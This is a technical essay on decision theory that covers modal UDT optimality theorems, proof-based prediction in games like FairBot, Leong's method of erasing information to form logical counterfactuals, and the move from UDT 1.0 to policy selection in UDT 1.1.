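(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves this formula. This is easy to check when the universe only runs the agent and never uses facts about what PA can prove about it, because checking the formula then takes only simple logic.

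The version of Newcomb's problem above and the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the universe runs the same program twice, are both provably extensional. The transparent Newcomb problem is too, if the predictor runs the agent and each of the four policies counts as a single action.

An extensional problem amounts to a table with one outcome for each action, and no agent can do better than the best outcome in the table. But the universe may calculate the table in a complicated way, so an agent may not be able to prove which outcome is best.

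A problem can stop being extensional if the universe uses proofs about the agent. For example, one agent might always take one box, while another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes if it isn't. Since PA is consistent, both agents take one box, but PA can prove this only about the first. A universe that rewards one-boxing only when PA can prove it would treat the two agents differently.

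### A problem on which a given theory loses

Benja Fallenstein used this setting to formalise an argument by a LessWrong user, drnickbone, that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. For any theory T, there is an "evil" problem that resembles the game with a copy of an FDT agent. The problem computes what T would do when facing it, then gives the second-best outcome to every agent that does the same thing and the best outcome to all others.

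The self-reference is well defined, because T refers to the universe only inside boxes and the fixed point theorem therefore gives a definite answer. The problem is also provably extensional, because the universe depends only on what the agent does. T gets the second-best outcome. If T takes action 1, an agent that always takes action 2 does better.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version with money. The agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if a given decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and holds $2,000 otherwise.

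| | XDT recommends the transparent box | XDT recommends the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who follows XDT gets | $1,000 | $0 |
| Someone who takes the other box gets | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits taking either box, the opaque box is empty, so a person who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT and may do better.

Now let XDT be FDT. An FDT agent takes the transparent box, because the opaque box would be empty if her theory recommended it. A CDT agent who can work this out knows that the opaque box holds $2,000, and takes it. The claim that FDT matches or outperforms CDT on every fair problem is therefore false if "fair" means "extensional".

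Defenders of FDT can't use the causal decision theorists' complaint about Newcomb's predictor against Skalse's problem, because the boxes hold the same amounts whoever arrives. Setting up the problem requires calculating what a theory recommends, but not predicting what the person will do.

Skalse considers other ways out. One is to say that the two agents face different problems, because each knows which theory she follows and so assigns different probabilities to the outcomes. But then EDT and CDT agents who can foresee their own choices also face different problems in Newcomb's case, and the EDT agent's million no longer counts against CDT. Another is to insist that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. That sounds like FDT's own reasoning, but it has the odd consequence that the right choice depends on the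 chooser's theory, because someone who takes the opaque box and leaves with $2,000 has surely not made a mistake.

A commenter on Fallenstein's work replied more usefully that such problems only pose a computation slightly too hard for the theory they target. To be sure of winning, a rival has to work out what that theory does, which takes longer than running the theory itself. An agent using the targeted theory could do equally well if it were told the result.

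An agent that always takes action 2 does no such computation, but whoever picked that agent for this problem either knew what T would do or was lucky. The reply does not refute the theorem. It proposes a more reasonable standard, which UDT can meet: a good theory should do as well as any rival when it has access to the same facts.

### Searching for proofs, best outcome first

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a version of UDT for this setting, usually called modal UDT. It follows these steps:

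1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst and put the actions in a fixed order.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the actions and ask of each whether the axioms prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
3. At the first proof, take that action and stop.
4. If no action has a proof, move to the next-best outcome and repeat.
5. If every search fails, take the first action.

Suppose an agent may open one of two doors. A prize is behind the left door if PA is consistent and behind the right door if it isn't. PA is consistent, so the prize is on the left. The problem is extensional because nothing about the agent affects where the prize is.

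| Question, in order | Using PA alone | Using PA plus "PA is consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| Does opening the left door win? | no proof | proof, so it opens the left door |
| Does opening the right door win? | no proof | not reached |
| Does opening the left door lose? | no proof | not reached |
| Does opening the right door lose? | proof, so it opens the right door | not reached |

With PA alone, the agent opens the wrong door. If PA could prove that opening the left door wins, the agent would open it. PA could also prove that the agent opens it, and therefore that the prize is on the left, which would mean proving its own consistency. There is no proof that the right door wins or that the left door loses, because the agent would act on it and show it to be false.

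But PA can prove that opening the right door loses. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the left door wins, and the agent would open the left door. So if the agent opens the right door, PA is consistent and the prize is on the left. The agent opens the losing door because that is the only door it has proved anything about. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent solves the problem at the first question.

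In November 2014, Fallenstein proved that this remedy works for every provably extensional problem. For each one, there are true axioms with which modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get.

The proof adds the problem's true table of actions and outcomes to PA as axioms. Let i be an action that leads to the best outcome in the table. It follows from the new axioms that agents who take i get that outcome, and extensionality lets the agent apply this to itself. The search therefore finds a proof about i no later than when it reaches the pair of i and that outcome.

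If the search finds a different proof earlier, the agent takes the action in that proof. Because all the axioms are true, it gets the outcome stated in the proof, which must be at least as good as the best in the table. The search cannot stop early at a misleading proof, one that holds only because the agent never takes the action, since the agent would then take the action and refute the proof.

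This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the extra axioms more or less contain the answer. It doesn't contradict the result about evil problems, because each problem gets its own axioms, and modal UDT with different axioms is strictly speaking a different theory. Each version still has its own evil problem, though another version may win on it.

### How much the agent has to know

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces the table with a weaker requirement. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if the agent's axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. If the rival takes action i and gets outcome j, extensionality gives a proof that "if I take i, I get j". Modal UDT's search will reach this pair unless it has already stopped at one with an equal or better outcome.

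This makes the commenter's standard precise. The agent that always takes action 2 beats modal UDT on its evil problem. It is trivial to prove that the agent takes action 2, but how much that action earns cannot be proved from modal UDT's axioms, because it depends on what modal UDT itself will do.

A comment under the same post simplifies the axioms by replacing the table of outcomes with a single axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. ¬□¹⊥ means that PA is consistent, ¬□²⊥ means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and each further axiom is stronger than the one before. George Boolos's work on provability logic had already proved that, for a large enough n, ¬□ⁿ⊥ settles every formula that such a problem needs.

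The two doors problem needs only n = 1. But no single n is enough for every problem, because for any fixed n, modal UDT has an evil problem that requires a larger n.

A theorem in the opposite direction shows that, within a certain class of agents, only a close relative of modal UDT can be optimal. The class consists of agents that always reach a decision and learn about the universe only by asking whether PA proves that a given action yields a given payoff. To do best on every simple table of payoffs, such an agent must take any action that it can prove it won't take, and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff. Without the first rule, there is some universe in which PA proves that the agent avoids a certain action, and the agent will still avoid that action however high its payoff is raised. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the optimality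 theorem also holds for versions of UDT that include this rule.

### When the universe predicts by proof

The universes so far find out what the agent does by running it. The optimality result fails for universes that try to prove what it does. Let a now mean "the agent takes action a" and consider two universes:

Universe 1: the agent gets the good outcome ↔ □a

Universe 2: the agent gets the good outcome ↔ □¬a

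The agent wins in universe 1 if PA proves that it takes action a, and in universe 2 if PA proves that it doesn't. An agent can win in universe 1 by always taking a, or in universe 2 by never taking it. But no agent whose choice depends only on what PA proves about the universe can win in both.

If one did, PA would prove that the agent takes a in universe 1 and refrains in universe 2. PA can also prove that if PA were inconsistent, the agent would do the same thing in both universes, because an inconsistent PA proves everything, so every question the agent asks would get the answer "yes". Together, these results would let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

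The problem arises for an agent that takes action a if it finds a proof that doing so wins, and otherwise refrains. In universe 1 it finds the proof, takes a and gets paid. In universe 2 there is no such proof, so it correctly refrains, but it gets nothing because PA cannot prove that it refrains. Such a proof would show that some statement has no proof in PA, and since an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, PA would be proving its own consistency.

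A program can determine that the agent refrains by running it, but a predictor that relies on PA cannot predict any choice that depends on a search having failed. These universes are not extensional, because two agents that both refrain can get different outcomes. They still seem fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's looser sense, since the payoff depends only on a prediction of what the agent will do. The formal definition therefore excludes some of the problems their claim covers.

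A stronger predictor helps a little. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If the universes use PA+100 to predict the agent, one agent can win in both by doing one thing when its proof search succeeds and another when it fails. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a stronger predictor doesn't restore optimality in general. It considers an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system after each failed search so that later searches can use the earlier failures. Even a predictor with more layers of axioms than the agent has searches can fail to predict the agent's choice. In one universe with payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, an agent that always takes the same action does better than escalating UDT.

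Prediction by proof can also help agents. FairBot is a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) derives this from Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proved X, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □X → X and hence X.

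Real programs can't search forever, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies DupocBot(k), which cooperates only if it finds a suitable proof of length at most k. Two copies cooperate with each other for every k above some threshold. Critch (2019) proved this assuming that checking a proof inside the system takes a proof whose length grows only in proportion to the original's. The 2026 paper instead proves that the length grows at most polynomially, which is enough for the two copies to cooperate.

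These theorems describe how particular programs behave against each other. They do not show that FairBot or DupocBot does as well as possible against every opponent, and the two universes above suggest that no proof-searching agent could.

One response is to exclude such opponents as unfair. *LDT and everything else can be irrational*, a LessWrong post about "logical decision theories" (the family that includes FDT and UDT), argues that no agent is rational in every problem. In a discussion, someone asked its author whether these theories are still the best on fair problems. The author replied that if bargaining against an LDT agent is not a fair problem, an LDT agent should not count as a fair agent either, because otherwise it would get credit for winning a contest it should be excluded from. The post's argument also works inside a restricted class of problems, provided the class of agents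 is restricted to match.

### How far the theorems support FDT

To determine what follows logically from the agent's choice, modal UDT searches for a proof of an ordinary "if … then" statement, while FDT needs a graph of logical dependence. None of the theorems gives a way to draw that graph.

The setting is also simpler than the problems people usually use to discuss FDT. It has no probabilities, so a 99% accurate predictor fits only if one treats the average payoff as the outcome. Modal UDT also requires determining whether a proof exists, which no program can always do for arithmetic. A program can always do this for formulas of GL, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time required can grow extremely fast with the formula's length.

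The theorems also don't settle the dispute over which agents to compare. In Newcomb's problem, someone who compares only choices made with the same money in the boxes can accept every theorem and still take both boxes.

The theorems give good support to a narrower claim. If the universe responds to the agent only by running it, and the agent has strong enough true axioms, then it can get the best outcome using only proofs about the consequences of its own choice, without a separate account of causation. The example of the agent at the two doors shows why the requirement on axioms matters.

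### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved to agents that use probabilities. Earlier research on agents that must prove their actions are good ran into obstacles from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on "tiling" for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility. An agent tiles if it keeps its properties over time. Tiling does not guarantee optimality, since an agent could preserve its way of deciding and still earn less than a rival.

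Sjölander proves the optimality of a rule under which each person should maximise her own utility rather than the average effect of an act in the population. The proof assumes that the relevant beliefs are correct and that a person's theory affects her utility only through her act. The rule is optimal in the sense that no other theory would produce higher average utility if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it.

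Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because the predictor may respond to signs of the theory itself. Sjölander therefore compares the theories there directly. Let Δ be the amount by which making everyone follow CDT rather than EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better on average only if

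Δ < (amount in the small box) / (amount in the large box)

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better whenever Δ exceeds 0.1 percentage points. The comparison assumes that theories that prescribe the same act for everyone lead to the same predictions, much as the informal fairness test requires. FDT would then tie with EDT, since both prescribe taking one box.

Another group of results comes from infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which an agent keeps a set of hypotheses without weighing them against each other, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers agents that repeatedly face the same problem against a perfect predictor. It gives a condition under which the policy that looks best to such an agent approaches the optimal one as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Roughly, the condition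 is that the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Newcomb's problem and the termite letter both satisfy it.

The transparent Newcomb problem does not. A perfect predictor would fill the large box for an agent that takes one box on seeing the million and both boxes otherwise. But the agent plans for the worst case, in which the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes on seeing the million, and so leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. It values its policy at $1,000 and has no reason to prefer it to always taking both boxes. If the predictor occasionally filled the box regardless of its prediction, the agent would sometimes get the chance to prove the prediction wrong, and over many rounds this difficulty would disappear.

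Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with imperfect predictors. The small box held $1 and the large one $10 or nothing, so one-boxing was the better policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy at each accuracy tested. However, it was given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so it only had to calculate the optimal policy, without learning anything about the problem.

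## Choosing which information to erase

The proof-searching agents in the theorems start with a fixed list of actions and look for proofs about each one. A person facing a decision problem described in words has knowledge about herself and her situation instead of such a list, and that knowledge may already imply what she will do.

Chris Leong's method, posted in January 2019 as *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, addresses this situation. Leong describes it informally, but it amounts to five steps:

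1. List what the agent knows about the problem and about herself.
2. Check which choices are consistent with the list.
3. If only one is, erase items until at least two are.
4. For each remaining choice, construct a complete world in which somebody makes it.
5. Compare the outcomes and endorse the choice made in the best world.

Constructing complete worlds sets the method apart from both CDT and FDT. Most of the difficulty lies in the erasing.

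### Complete worlds and altered ones

Leong calls the complete worlds "raw counterfactuals". Making one involves building a causal model of the actual world and replacing parts of it until the result is a different world with no contradictions, including in its past. Leong wants consistency because we care about what could have happened, and an inconsistent world could not have happened.

CDT uses what Leong calls "decision counterfactuals", which change the choice but leave the past unchanged. Suppose someone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and we ask what would have happened if she had cooperated. In the decision counterfactual, up to the moment of choice she is still the kind of person who defects, and then she inexplicably cooperates.

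This is usually a good shortcut. Working out how her past would have to differ for her to cooperate would take a lot of effort, and outside textbook problems nobody has the data. The answer also rarely depends on her past. If she picks up a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill, she ends up with $1 regardless of what led her to do it.

The shortcut fails when a consistent past would differ in a way that affects the agent's payoff. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box was already that sort of person when the predictor examined her. CDT changes her choice but keeps the prediction fixed. With raw counterfactuals the prediction differs too. This requires no backward causation, because we are comparing two whole worlds and nobody in either changes the past.

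Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask what determinism implies about acting differently. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) argues that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at least one of two plausible statements. The first is that if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws. The second is that if you had chosen differently, the universe would still have begun in the same way. Using a decision counterfactual is like rejecting the first statement, and using a raw counterfactual means rejecting the second. Gallow thinks both statements seem true when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of your choice. So Leong's worlds are consistent, but strictly speaking, imagining that you picked up the other bill means imagining a different history of the universe.

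FDT comes closer to a raw counterfactual than CDT because it changes every process that depends on the agent's decision function, including the prediction. But one inconsistency remains, because an agent whose function f actually returns a on input x still has to suppose that f(x) = b. Leong instead proposes finding a different function f′ for which f′(x) = b is true, and replacing f with f′ in every linked process.

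Yudkowsky and Soares rejected imagining that the agent runs a different function, because the predictor would have studied the old one. Leong avoids this objection by replacing the old function with f′ everywhere, including in the agent the predictor examined. In the alternative world, the predictor therefore forecast her choice correctly, and nothing impossible happens.

The difficulty is that f′ belongs to a different agent. Leong requires it to have "certain as of yet unstated similarities" to f. The most similar function would differ from f only on the input x, but a predictor who judges people by their general character would then mispredict the new agent, because her character would be the same as the original agent's. If f′ differs more widely, the prediction is right, but it is less clear that the original agent can learn anything about her own options from the comparison.

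Putting f′ into every linked process also requires knowing which processes are linked, the problem Yudkowsky and Soares left open. Leong thinks the method makes this easier because it starts from a causal model in which somebody has already identified the agent, rather than from a description of atoms. That helps with a predictor who examined the agent, since the model already contains the examination. It helps less with the two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, which have no causal connection.

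### Judging from outside and from inside

Whether an agent needs to erase anything depends partly on who is asking. In what Leong calls an external problem, an observer outside the situation compares the agents who might be in it. The observer wants to find the agent who gets the most, but the agents may want something else or choose at random.

Newcomb's problem needs no erasure when viewed this way, because its description doesn't specify what the agent will do. With a perfect predictor, there are two complete, consistent worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, there are four consistent worlds, two for each action. The observer averages over each pair to get expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

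The forum user Shminux reaches the same verdict in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, comparing people to passengers who feel as if they were driving. On this view, deciding means discovering which possible world is actual, and with a perfect predictor there is no possible world in which a two-boxer wins.

In a reflective problem, the agent thinks about her own decision with full knowledge of her source code. She looks for the decision that maximises utility for a utility maximiser, rather than just the decision that maximises utility, as in an external problem. This can leave only one candidate. Suppose an agent choosing between the $1 bill and the $100 bill knows that she always takes whatever she values most. She can infer that she will take the $100, so taking the $1 is inconsistent with what she knows. The five-and-ten problem, a standard test for agents who reason about themselves,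 has the same form. Leong notes that two options remain only if they are exactly tied or if the agent can't prove what she will do.

An agent who knows herself well enough therefore needs erasure for almost every choice, not just in strange cases involving predictors. She might avoid it by comparing her options before working out which one she will take, but this doesn't help if the evidence is already in front of her, as with the transparent boxes.

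With the two bills, she can forget that she maximises utility without losing anything, but in other cases she may need that knowledge. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* points out that knowing she is a maximiser also gives her evidence about her future actions, how many other maximisers there are, and what her clones will do. If her payoff depends on her later choices, forgetting how she makes them can distort her comparison of the options.

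### Erasing the sight of the million

In the transparent Newcomb problem, even an outside observer has to erase something. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees a million dollars in the large box. Her list then contains three items:

- The predictor filled the large box if and only if it foresaw that she would take that box alone on seeing it full, and it is never wrong.
- The large box is full.
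- She takes the large box alone.

The third item follows from the other two, so taking both boxes is inconsistent with what she knows. Crossing out her choice is not enough, because she could deduce it again from the full box. She has to erase the sight of the money as well. If she keeps only the predictor's rule, Leong finds two worlds to compare:

| Her choice | What she sees | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
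| One box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty box | $1,000 |

Leong endorses taking one box. Some people defend the same choice by arguing that the agent might be a simulation whose answer determines what goes into the real box. Leong doesn't rely on this argument, because a predictor might work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without fully simulating the agent.

Erasing the information changes the question from what someone who sees a million dollars should do to which agent ends up with the most money, whatever she saw. Leong considers this a natural way to widen the question, but Wolfgang Schwarz disputes it when he compares only people who see two full boxes. A causal decision theorist can accept that both worlds are consistent and still deny that they are the right worlds to compare.

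The predictor's rule also has a gap. To decide whether to fill the box, the predictor has to know what the agent would do on seeing it full, but a two-boxer can never see a full box. Leong's solution is to give the agent's program an input that represents a full box and record its output. A program can respond to such an input even if it could never be in the situation the input describes.

One commenter on the post offers a case in which this matters more. A perfect predictor cooks you a dinner, chosen from the dishes it predicts you will eat. You dislike pudding, and you are looking at a pudding. Your knowledge implies that you will eat it. But the best policy is to refuse, because someone who would refuse pudding never gets it. (The story also has to specify what happens if there is nothing you would eat. The commenter suggests that you get no dinner.)

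The commenter thinks a decision can literally make a bad situation inconsistent, and that we can sensibly ask what an agent would do in a situation she will never be in. Leong prefers to speak only of inputs that represent such situations. The commenter replies that the evidence about what an agent will do may not be an input, because she might predict her own action by thinking about it. In that case, she would have to forget both what she saw and her conclusions, as well as anything that would let her reach them again.

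Leong's table has a different problem. It leaves out the world of an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, but only the large one on seeing it empty. The predictor leaves her large box empty, and she takes it and gets nothing. Her world is as consistent as the other two, so after the erasure "takes one box" covers one outcome worth $1,000,000 and another worth $0. Leong's statement that the reward depends only on whether the agent ends up taking one box or two is therefore not quite right. Excluding her as too foolish to consider would solve the problem, but it would mean keeping some knowledge of how the agent makes decisions. Comparing whole policies instead of single choices also solves it.

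### Blurring instead of forgetting

Leong credits Shminux with a similar argument in the post "Logical Counterfactuals are Low Res". If you describe a person molecule by molecule, deterministic physics allows her only one action, but if you describe her only as a healthy adult who likes money, she might do several things. On this approach, the alternatives come from using a coarser model that leaves out the details that determine her choice.

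People already do something close to this, since nobody has a molecular description of herself. Leong objects that it only adds noise to the model, whereas erasure removes specific information that doesn't affect the outcome. The difference matters in the transparent-boxes problem because the fact that reveals the agent's choice is an obvious one, a million dollars in plain view. A model coarse enough to lose that fact would probably lose the predictor's rule too.

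A coarse model can also lump together actions that have different consequences. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) describe this problem for causal models in general. If two interventions have different effects in a detailed model but become the same intervention in a simplified one, the simplified model can't reproduce both effects. "Takes one box" has this defect in Leong's table, because it merges the woman who gets a million with the woman who gets nothing.

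These examples suggest a more exact version of Leong's idea that the erased information should not affect the outcome. Let K be what remains on the list after the erasure. Then K has to satisfy two conditions:

1. For each available choice, at least one world consistent with K contains that choice.
2. If two worlds consistent with K contain the same choice, they have the same outcome.

Leong does not state the conditions in this form, but treats it as a failure when agents who make the same choice get different rewards. If the problem involves chance, the second condition should compare the probabilities of outcomes. The list can omit the full box because K still contains the predictor's rule, which determines the payoff given the agent's policy.

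### Whether erasure picks out the fair problems

The two conditions make it possible to check Leong's tentative suggestion that erasure works on the fair problems.

Erasure works on every extensional problem, at least from outside. Suppose an outside observer erases everything about the agent and keeps only the rules of the problem. The first condition holds because for each action there is an agent who always takes it. The second condition then requires that any two agents who act alike get the same outcome, which is the definition of an extensional problem.

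The converse fails, because the observer may keep some facts about the agent. Suppose the predictor looks only at nationality and fills the large box for Scots. The agent knows she is a Scot and erases only her choice and whatever implies it. Two consistent worlds remain, one in which she takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and one in which she takes both and gets $1,001,000. Both conditions hold and taking both boxes is better, but the problem fails the swap check.

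Erasure is harder to apply when a mind reader rewards agents for following EDT. If the observer erases which theory the agent follows, two agents can behave identically and get different rewards, so the second condition fails. The condition holds if the observer counts theories as the options, and following EDT is then the best option. Leong would presumably reject counting theories as options, since an agent can't choose her theory after seeing the rewards. So whether erasure works depends on what counts as a choice, and consistency alone doesn't determine that.

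### What remains open

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* concludes that the problem of logical counterfactuals is knowing which information to erase so that the alternatives are perfectly consistent. Leong leaves it to future work to find out exactly when this is possible and to develop general techniques for doing it. Leong suggests that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem to solve.

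What is kept matters because it can determine what depends on the agent. Leong illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each player will choose A after learning either that the other will choose A or that both will choose the same. A player who learns the first fact sees the other's choice as fixed, while a player who learns the second sees it as linked to their own. If each learns a different fact, they will disagree about whether their choices are linked, although they are in the same game.

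The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how much can turn on this. Take the payoffs from Topper's simulations, and suppose a player knows that she will cooperate, that her twin will cooperate, and that they will do the same thing. Any two of these facts imply the third. To free her own choice, she has to erase it along with one of the other two:

| What she keeps | If she cooperates | If she defects | Better choice |
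|---|---|---|---|
| Her twin will cooperate | 7 | 10 | Defect |
| They will do the same thing | 7 | 4 | Cooperate |

Both erasures produce consistent worlds and satisfy the two conditions, but they lead to opposite choices. Forgetting as little as possible doesn't help to choose between them, because each fact she might keep carries exactly one bit of information if all four combinations of actions were equally likely to begin with.

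Academic philosophers have proposed rules for what to hold fixed. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* argues that an option's value depends on how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where you take that option and every fact your decision doesn't causally affect stays as it actually is. In the twin case, this rule holds the twin's cooperation fixed and so recommends defecting. FDT's defenders want a different answer, and they would need an equally definite rule of their own.

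The problem also arises outside FDT. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that knowing the consequences of one's choices in advance creates no new problem for CDT. Gallow thinks some of the apparent problems are really about how we should suppose that things had gone differently.

Leong's suggestion about problems that aren't decision problems excludes very little without a rule about which erasures are allowed. Erasing enough information nearly always produces consistent alternatives, even if that means dropping the predictor or the twin's similarity to the agent. Leong returned to the limits of the erasure framing in November 2019.

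The same commenter objects that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong concedes having slightly exaggerated in saying that a criterion for erasing would solve logical counterfactuals "for free", because we would still have to explain why raw counterfactuals matter. But Leong thinks that would be easier than explaining why we should care about inconsistent worlds. The commenter answers that a robot has a clear set of possible actions even if it can predict its own behaviour, but lacks a way to work out the consequences of the actions it won't take.

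They also disagree about who should do the erasing. The commenter complains that Leong makes erasure a tool for theorists, who use it to turn trivial problems into meaningful ones, when the agent herself has to judge her options. Leong has a more modest aim and would be happy with a criterion that let an outside observer say whether an agent had decided well. In another exchange under the post, Leong is asked why there should be any good way to choose what to forget, other than analysing each problem by hand, which requires the outside view that the agent lacks. Leong replies that even a method limited to hand analysis would be useful, because it would expose the assumptions behind people's intuitions, but admits to having spent little time on how to choose.

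Nobody seems to have published a general criterion since then. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, by the forum user Bunthut, is a partial attempt that meets the same difficulty in logic. Bunthut imagines a network with a node for every statement and a connection wherever one step of inference turns a statement into an equivalent one. A proof is then a path through the network. Supposing that a true statement is false requires changing more than that statement, because one could still prove the same things from its double negation. Similarly, an agent who forgets her choice but still sees the full box can work out her choice again.

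Bunthut therefore cuts the network along a set of statements, chosen so that every proof of the target passes through at least one of them. Each statement keeps its truth value or takes the opposite one. Bunthut then disables certain inferences that would lead back to the truth, and sees what follows from the altered set. This defines what would follow if a given set of statements had different truth values, but an agent wants to suppose only one thing, such as that her function returns "two boxes". Bunthut has no rule for choosing which set to cut or which values to assign, and suggests that a single supposition may not have unique consequences without more information about the context in which someone asks about it.

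## Choosing a policy when erasing one decision is not enough

An agent who forgets how she decides may lose knowledge she needs. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong adds a second round to the transparent Newcomb problem. In that round, an agent who took one box chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who took both chooses between nothing and $10 million.

Suppose that, to compare one box with two, she erases everything about how she makes decisions, including the fact that she prefers more money to less. As far as she knows, she might then do anything in the second round:

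| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $10 million | $10,001,000 |

"Takes one box" and "takes both boxes" now each cover two outcomes, so the erasure has failed. She might try to fix this by treating her later options as equally likely. One-boxing is then worth $1,001,500 on average and two-boxing $5,001,000, so she takes both boxes, which happens to be the right choice.

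The same reasoning goes wrong if the $10 million is reduced to $1.5 million. Two-boxing is now worth only $751,000 on average, so she takes one box, then chooses the $2,000 and ends up with $1,002,000. She could have taken both boxes and then the $1.5 million, for a total of $1,501,000. Her mistake was to give equal weight to a future in which she turns down $1.5 million for nothing. With these rules, averaging leads to the wrong choice whenever the largest prize is between $1,001,000 and $2,001,000.

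She can't simply hold on to the fact that she prefers more money, because together with the payoffs it also implies her first choice.

Leong's solution is to "collapse" the three decisions into one by choosing a policy that covers them all: which boxes to take, what to do after taking one, and what to do after taking both. There are eight policies, and each leads to exactly one total. The agent can safely forget that she prefers more money, because each policy already specifies her later choice.

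In this example she could also work backwards, settling the second round first by taking the $2,000 or the $1.5 million, and then comparing $1,002,000 with $1,501,000. But working backwards fails when somebody predicts the later choice and acts on the prediction. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on making UDT computable, gives the example of Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a predictor will drive her to town only if it expects her to pay $10,000 on arrival. If she works backwards, she concludes that she will have no reason to pay once she is in town, so the predictor leaves her to die. She does better by comparing policies, because a policy of paying on arrival saves her life for $10,000.

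### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Wei Dai's UDT went through the same change. In McAllister's notation, the original version, now called UDT 1.0, rates an output Y on input X as follows:

EU(Y, given input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

M(X, Y, E) is the probability of history E if the program returns Y on input X. Dai recalls assuming that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best overall policy, and then finding an apparent counterexample. Dai quotes the passage describing this in the discussion of *UDT1.01*.

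In Dai's counterexample, two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 can suppose that it returns A on input 1, but it can't infer from this what copy 2 returns on input 2. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, its own options are tied. Copy 2 is in the same position, and if both break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

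UDT 1.0 can succeed if whoever assigns its probabilities coordinates the copies in advance. For example, they could make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A.

Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares the four ways of assigning A or B to the two numbers before looking at its own number. Two of these assignments each earn the copies $20 in total, and the other two earn nothing. Because both copies run the same calculation, they settle on the same assignment, say A for 1 and B for 2. Each copy then looks at its number and chooses the letter assigned to it.

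More generally, one can think of the agent's versions in different situations as a team with a shared goal. Each member's action may be the best response to the others' even though the team could do better. Suppose two copies win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. A copy that assumes the other will press button 1 presses button 1 too. Choosing a policy for the whole team avoids this problem.

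Choosing a whole policy requires a much longer search than choosing a single action. For example, an agent might make ten choices in a row, with two options each time, and see one of two signals between consecutive choices. She could face 1,023 different situations, so she has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* points out that no shortcut works in every possible world, because for any policy there could be a world that rewards that policy and punishes all the others. A practical version would have to assume something about the kinds of world it might face.

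Choosing policies also changes which problems count as fair. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair for an updateless theory if the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any input, including inputs she never receives. For a theory that updates, the payoff must depend only on her behaviour given the inputs she actually receives. An optimality claim for policies therefore covers more problems than one for actions.

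### One volunteer among a thousand

FDT also has action-based and policy-based versions, and the LessWrong post *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a game in which they seem to disagree. A thousand agents use the same deterministic decision procedure and cannot communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not gets $1 million, but volunteers get nothing back.

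If the agents all see the same thing, they all act alike. Either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or no one does and everyone gets nothing, so they should not volunteer. But if each agent learns that she has a different number from 1 to 1,000, one of them could volunteer while the rest do not.

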